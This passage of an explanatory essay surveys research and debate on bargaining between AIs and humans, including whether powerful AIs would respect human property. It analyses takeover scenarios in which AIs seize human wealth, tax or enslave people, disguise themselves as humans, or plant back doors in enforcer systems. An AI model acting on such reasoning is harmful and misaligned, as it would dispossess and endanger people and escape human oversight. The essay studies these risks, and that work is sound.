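Oesterheld and colleagues tried to build such agents from language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and wanted the model to respond to both the same way. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples, worked much better than explaining the idea in a prompt.

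A three-step procedure worked about as well as fine-tuning and had the fewest side effects on the model's behaviour elsewhere. The model first checks whether a message contains a threat to burn money. If it does, the model, in a fresh context, rewrites it as an ordinary threat. The model then responds to the rewritten version in another fresh context, without seeing the original, because a model that knew the threat was harmless might be less willing to give in. In a fourth method, Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned the model to do the rewriting.

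In these scenarios the model could only give in or refuse, but real negotiators could also make a counteroffer or call the police. A surrogate goal also doesn't help A and B agree on a division. If A threatened to sabotage B's computers unless A got 71.4 units, a surrogate goal could at best turn this into a threat by A to waste some of its own resources.

### Would AIs keep a separate convention for humans?

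An AI that follows conventions only for advantage should treat humans and AIs differently whenever it expects them to behave differently. Many language models already make this distinction. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) tested 28 models on a game in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. Twenty-one guessed lower against AIs than against humans. Twelve moved quickly to the theoretical answer of zero when told they were playing AIs, but guessed about 20 against humans. Most of Araujo and Uhlig's models likewise offered more to humans than to other AIs.

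Two groups can develop separate conventions even if they differ only in appearance. Axtell and colleagues gave half their agents a dark tag and half a light one, and let each agent remember how opponents with each tag had behaved. In some runs, all the agents came to split equally. In others, agents split equally within their own group, but dark agents took 70 per cent when they bargained with light agents. O'Connor (2025) explains that an equal split is special in a single group because nothing marks out who should get more. Once agents can see who belongs to which group, a rule that dark agents get more coordinates their claims just as well.

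Suppose the convention was for AIs to claim 70 of 100 units and for humans to accept 30. An AI would do better by claiming half only if more than about 29 per cent of the humans it remembered had demanded half. Until then, humans who insisted on half would get nothing from AIs that claimed 70. If the convention was instead to split equally, AIs would have to demand 70 units in more than 40 per cent of bargains before humans did better by accepting 30. The equal convention is therefore harder to upset, but a convention that favours AIs could still last a long time once it formed.

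The relative size of the groups may also matter. *The cultural Red King effect* reports that a minority tends to get less in simulated bargaining, because its members meet members of the majority more often than the reverse. If AI agents came to greatly outnumber humans, humans might get less for the same reason. Power can have a similar effect. *Power by Association* (LaCroix and O'Connor, 2020) studies how individuals who aren't weak themselves can still lose out because of their group. A few very powerful AIs might therefore lead people to accept worse terms from all AIs.

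So far, a separate convention for dealing with humans seems more likely to favour them. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, put 64 language model agents into two arbitrary groups and had them divide points between pairs of recipients. The agents favoured their own group when the other group also consisted of AIs. When told that the other group was human, they stopped favouring their own and divided the points almost equally. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a norm of treating humans well that the models learned in training. But the favouritism could return when agents were unsure whether the others really were human.

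Separate conventions would also give AIs a reason to disguise themselves as humans. If AIs conceded 50 units to humans but only 40 to unfamiliar AIs, an AI that could pass for a human would gain 10 units per bargain. In response, AIs might offer only 40 to anyone who couldn't prove they were human. It is also unclear which convention would apply to an AI that bargains on a person's behalf.

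## If humans cannot enforce a split, what else could hold an AI to one?

An AI that is sure to beat humans doesn't need them to accept its terms. It might still spare them because it fears what other AIs would do, wants what humans produce, or would give up very little by sparing them. But a reason to let humans live, or to leave them some property, may be far too weak to make the AI leave them half.

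### The fear of being next

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed, as an ideal, AI systems whose values humans could prove to be benign. The economist Hanson, in *Chalmers Reply #2*, thought contract law was safer. Older generations could save for retirement and pay younger ones to preserve old loyalties, and courts would enforce these contracts like any others. Superintelligent descendants would then hesitate to cheat humans, because doing so might undermine the contracts their own society depended on.

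Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, extends this reasoning to property in *The case for AI property rights*. His example is Alaska, where property outside federal land is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and they would win any war that followed. He thinks they hold back partly out of concern for Alaskans, but mainly because all other owners would wonder whether they were next. People would then work and invest less, so even those who kept their property would find less to buy.

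On this view, AIs that own property would leave human property alone for the same reason, even if humans no longer did any useful work. Assadi points to the economic collapse in Russia after the Bolsheviks began seizing land and factories in 1918. But Russia was also in a civil war, and the Bolsheviks took property from people whose work the economy needed. Taking property from people who produce nothing might do much less damage.

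How afraid would an AI have to be? Suppose humans own a share h of all wealth, and the AIs can seize it at no cost and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Let q be the chance that an AI later loses everything because the seizure set a precedent. For every unit of wealth that the AIs would hold after the seizure, they hold 1 − h now. They keep that unit with probability 1 − q, so they do better to leave humans alone when

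q > h.

If humans own 1 per cent of all wealth, a seizure is deterred if each AI thinks it would then have just over a 1 per cent chance of being next to lose everything. If humans own half, each AI must think this more likely than not. If the seizure would also destroy a fifth of all wealth, the chance needed to protect half falls from 50 to 37.5 per cent, and a human share below a fifth is safe even if no AI fears being next. Fear of the precedent still protects a small share much better than an equal one.

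Secure property rights don't keep each side's share of wealth constant, either. Assadi expects AIs to end up owning most things, because they will earn more than humans and invest the proceeds. Suppose humans start with 95 per cent of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 5 per cent a year while the AIs' grows by 20 per cent. Even if nobody stole anything, the AIs would own half of all wealth after about 22 years and 95 per cent after about 44.

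### Which owners would count?

An AI fears the precedent set when others break a rule only if that rule also protects the AI. "Respect all owners" and "respect owners who can fight back" could both keep the peace among AIs, but only the first protects humans who can't fight back.

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to the precedent argument. They imagine two AIs that agree to leave each other's things alone but don't count humans as owners. If one then robbed humans, the other wouldn't consider it theft, just as nobody considers it theft when a farmer takes a hen's eggs. They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They expect the humans there to end up with nearly all the power despite the laws.

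There might also be no other AI to fear. One system could outgrow all its rivals, or several could merge or build a single successor to pursue their combined goals. Assadi accepts that the argument fails if one AI can do everything alone, but puts the chance of runaway improvement in AI software at only 5 to 10 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is hard to say whether a single AI will dominate.

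Even with many AIs, precedents matter less if the AIs can inspect each other's minds. An AI could then check that its partner would rob humans but never another AI. Assadi doubts that inspection will work that well, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves. Two AIs could build a third to enforce their agreements, but one of them might hide a back door in it. If AIs still have to judge each other partly by past behaviour, robbing humans could damage an AI's reputation.

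In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 episode of the AI-risk podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan suggests that AIs could take property only from those who do nothing useful. Assadi replies that newer systems may make any AI obsolete, and an AI that had saved for that day wouldn't want a rule that let others take property from useless owners. The most advanced AIs might never expect to become obsolete, but they could still fear a strike by weaker AIs that did. Filan objects that the strongest AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the freed computers. Assadi answers that the weaker AIs might destroy those computers first, and that the economy might always need small, cheap systems for repetitive work.

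The same reply applies to the rule "respect owners who can fight back". An AI that can defend itself today may be helpless against next year's systems, and others may disagree about how strong it is. An AI that isn't sure it will stay strong has reason to prefer a rule that protects every owner.

The reply doesn't work against "respect AIs, but not humans", because that rule would still protect an obsolete AI. The line between AIs and humans is also easy to see, and nobody has to measure anyone's strength or usefulness to apply it. In Axtell and colleagues' simulations, a visible tag was enough to produce separate conventions. This rule is therefore the most serious rival to "respect all owners".

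Assadi asks why AIs would unite against humans instead of forming coalitions with some of them. The answer may depend on how humans treat AIs. Assadi thinks denying AIs all rights would make the division between humans and AIs more obvious, and cites slave revolts that ended in indiscriminate massacres of free people. But if AIs and humans owned shares in the same companies, AIs would find it harder to take human property without disturbing their own.

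#### Animals, Tasmania and the Cherokees

People have long denied other species the rights they grant each other. Filan points out that humans kill pigs without worrying that a more capable species will do the same to them. Assadi answers that pigs don't respect anyone else's rights, and that most people have never thought about how AIs might judge them, whereas AIs will know that more advanced systems are coming. But people who work on AI risk have had every chance to think about how AIs might judge them, and Filan observes that most of them still aren't vegetarian.

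Unlike many animals, humans can understand an offer. Assadi thinks people would pay ants to clean the insides of pipes if ants could grasp the idea of a wage. Humans also do not need to understand everything an AI does. A man selling ice cream on a beach may know nothing about Amazon's corporate structure, but his property is safe from Amazon because both belong to the same legal system.

Assadi finds only one plausible case in which taking everything from a weaker people was clearly in the stronger side's interest. On Assadi's account, rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many technologies. When Europeans arrived around 1800, they found no Tasmanian government to negotiate with. They killed many of the Tasmanians and moved the survivors to a penal colony. Assadi attributes this to the huge gap in technology and the absence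 of a shared property system. Humans would face a similar danger if a powerful society of AIs appeared suddenly, but less if AIs gradually joined human institutions.

The Cherokees are a harder case for Assadi's view. They had adopted modern farming and a government similar to the American one, and had signed treaties with the United States, which under President Andrew Jackson drove them off their land anyway. Assadi considers this irrational because it gave other tribes good reason not to trust American promises. But that distrust came from other Native Americans, and nothing in Assadi's account suggests that white settlers began to fear for their own farms. The settlers apparently didn't think the precedent applied to them. AIs could likewise rob humans without fearing that other AIs would rob them.

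Precedents can also make matters worse. Filan imagines that each AI has a 0.5 per cent chance of trying to seize human property, even though this would be irrational. With 100 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one tries is 39 per cent, and the first theft gives the others less reason to hold back. Assadi thinks that AIs might police each other to prevent this. Assadi still puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 per cent if humans give AIs property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

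### Making trade worth more than war

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to have the right to own property, make contracts and sue for harm. Their argument relies on what humans and AIs could gain from trade. They start with a game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
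| **Humans ignore AI** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if they had left each other alone. A contract not to fight wouldn't help, because if one side broke it and won, there might be no court left to enforce it.

But courts can enforce smaller deals, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing power. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained from a surprise attack.

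Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower value that a party places on later gains, and suggest that including it would generally just raise the number of exchanges needed. But if each exchange is worth only δ times as much as the one before, endless trade is worth

3/(1 − δ),

which is more than 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, trade can beat a surprise attack as long as its value falls by less than about 20 per cent a year. With one exchange a month, the limit is about 0.7 per cent. Below the threshold for δ, no number of exchanges is enough.

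Even when trade is worth more, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because the game is a stag hunt, like Goldstein's model of restraint in war. Salib and Goldstein think law could then act as a focal point. Giving AIs enforceable rights would show that humans intend to trade, which would make it safer for AIs to trade too.

This argument supports peace, but not equal shares. The equal gains of 3 per exchange are an assumption of the model. If the AI gained 5 and humans gained 1, trade would still be worth more than a surprise attack, after 1,001 exchanges for the AI and 5,001 for humans. Humans could therefore have good reason to keep the peace even if the AI took five-sixths of the gains.

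### When human labour adds little

Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI might hire humans even if it were better than them at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage. They give the example of a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could complete her own tax return in half an hour. She would lose $500 of paid work by doing so, so she gains by paying a slower accountant $300. An AI that is short of computer chips might likewise pay humans to maintain its servers so that it could use its chips for something more valuable.

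Comparative advantage protects humans only if they don't use up what the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let humans starve. Suppose a person's work saves the AI 10 units of computing a day, but the energy and land that keep the person alive could provide 50. Even if the person worked for nothing, the AI would gain more by taking the energy and land. Comparative advantage gives an AI a reason to hire people who will be there anyway, but it may not be a reason to keep them alive.

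The game's outcome also depends on how much human work is worth. If each exchange were worth 0.3 instead of 3, trade would need 16,667 exchanges to beat a surprise attack. If both sides knew exactly when human work would become worthless, trade might break down long before then, as cooperation can in any game with a known last round. Salib and Goldstein note that their result requires a game with no fixed end.

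Salib and Goldstein also limit their claim to AIs of moderate power. An AI that could defeat humans with almost no loss to itself, and needed nothing from them, would attack whether or not it had rights. Rights could help an AI reach that point by letting it accumulate wealth. They therefore suggest forbidding AIs to improve themselves without human oversight. They also suggest preparing a way to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt an AI much more than it would hurt most people.

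### Trading, taxing or stealing

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) models a superintelligence that cares nothing for humans and wants zinc that they own. It can buy or steal the zinc. If humans can punish theft at a lower cost than the loss it causes them, the AI expects punishment for stealing and buys the zinc.

Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish, but that humans can move some of their production to a rival AI's territory. If the first AI steals everything, it gets a large amount once and much less afterwards. It may do better by taking a smaller amount every year, so that humans stay. An AI with no rivals has a similar reason to take less, because people who expect to lose everything stop producing more than they need. Thompson describes this AI as a rational autocrat that taxes its subjects.

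Let S be what the AI gets in the year that it steals everything, s what it gets in each later year, and T what it gets each year from taxation. The AI taxes instead of stealing when

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s),

where δ is the value it places on next year's zinc relative to this year's. If stealing brings 100 units now and 20 a year afterwards, while taxation brings 60 every year, the AI taxes as long as δ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects a system with no natural lifespan to be patient enough. In the AXRP interview, Assadi describes a similar choice by the Mongols, who planned to kill the Chinese population and turn the land into pasture until an adviser persuaded them to collect taxes instead.

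In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. Humans can then produce just enough to live on until the AI pays in advance for more, because it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. If buying zinc is worth 50 to the AI on delivery and ignoring humans is worth 40, it pays in advance as long as waiting reduces the value of the zinc by no more than a fifth. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if humans can't punish the AI and have nowhere else to go, and the AI cares little about the future.

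But every version assumes that human production is worth having. Suppose the AI could get rid of the humans, mine the zinc with its own machines, and earn 70 a year. Stealing would then bring 100 in the first year and 70 in each later year, always more than 60, so the AI would steal no matter how patient it was. Thompson rules this out by assuming that the AI has better uses for its computing power, which is comparative advantage again.

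Even when it works, this kind of restraint may leave humans very badly off. The AI pays the market price only when humans can punish it or when it has to pay in advance. Otherwise it takes whatever brings it the most over time. Thompson accepts that this could amount to slavery, in which the AI provides food, health care and education only as far as they raise output. It would have no reason of its own to support people who couldn't work.

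### Leaving humans a small share

An AI might become so rich that it would lose almost nothing by leaving humans something. The Earth receives less than a two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could collect the rest would give up very little by leaving the Earth alone. In the AXRP interview, Assadi responds similarly to the fear that AIs would use human bodies as raw material, noting that bodies contain only a tiny part of the matter that humans control. Filan agrees, but notes that people need many other things to stay alive.

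An AI still confined to the Earth would have to give up more. Eight billion people living as densely as people in Bangladesh, at about 1,300 per square kilometre, would occupy about 4 per cent of the world's land, and farming currently takes about a third. But a fast-growing AI could soon make up for a modest concession. If its resources doubled every year, giving up 5 per cent at the start would set it back 27 days, and giving up half would set it back a year. A 27-day delay might matter little to an AI with no rivals, but an AI racing against others might refuse to accept it.

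An AI that gained nothing by sparing humans would prefer to keep even a tiny share for itself. But the smaller the share, the weaker its reason for leaving it to humans can be. By the earlier condition, q > h, a chance of just over one in 1,000 that taking everything would ruin the AI is enough for it to leave humans a thousandth. The danger might come from another AI or from human sabotage. Slight concern for humans could have the same effect. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares find it absurd that AIs would let humans own nearly everything on Earth, but this objection is much weaker when the human share is a thousandth.

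A reason just strong enough to make an AI leave humans a thousandth of the total would have to be 500 times stronger to make it leave them half. The weaker reason may not protect everyone, either, because an AI that only wanted the human species to survive could keep a few thousand people alive and take all the land they didn't need.

If the AI left a thousandth of the total to humanity, people might still live very well. If the total grew ten-thousandfold, their share would be ten times everything that exists today, while the AI kept the other 99.9 per cent.
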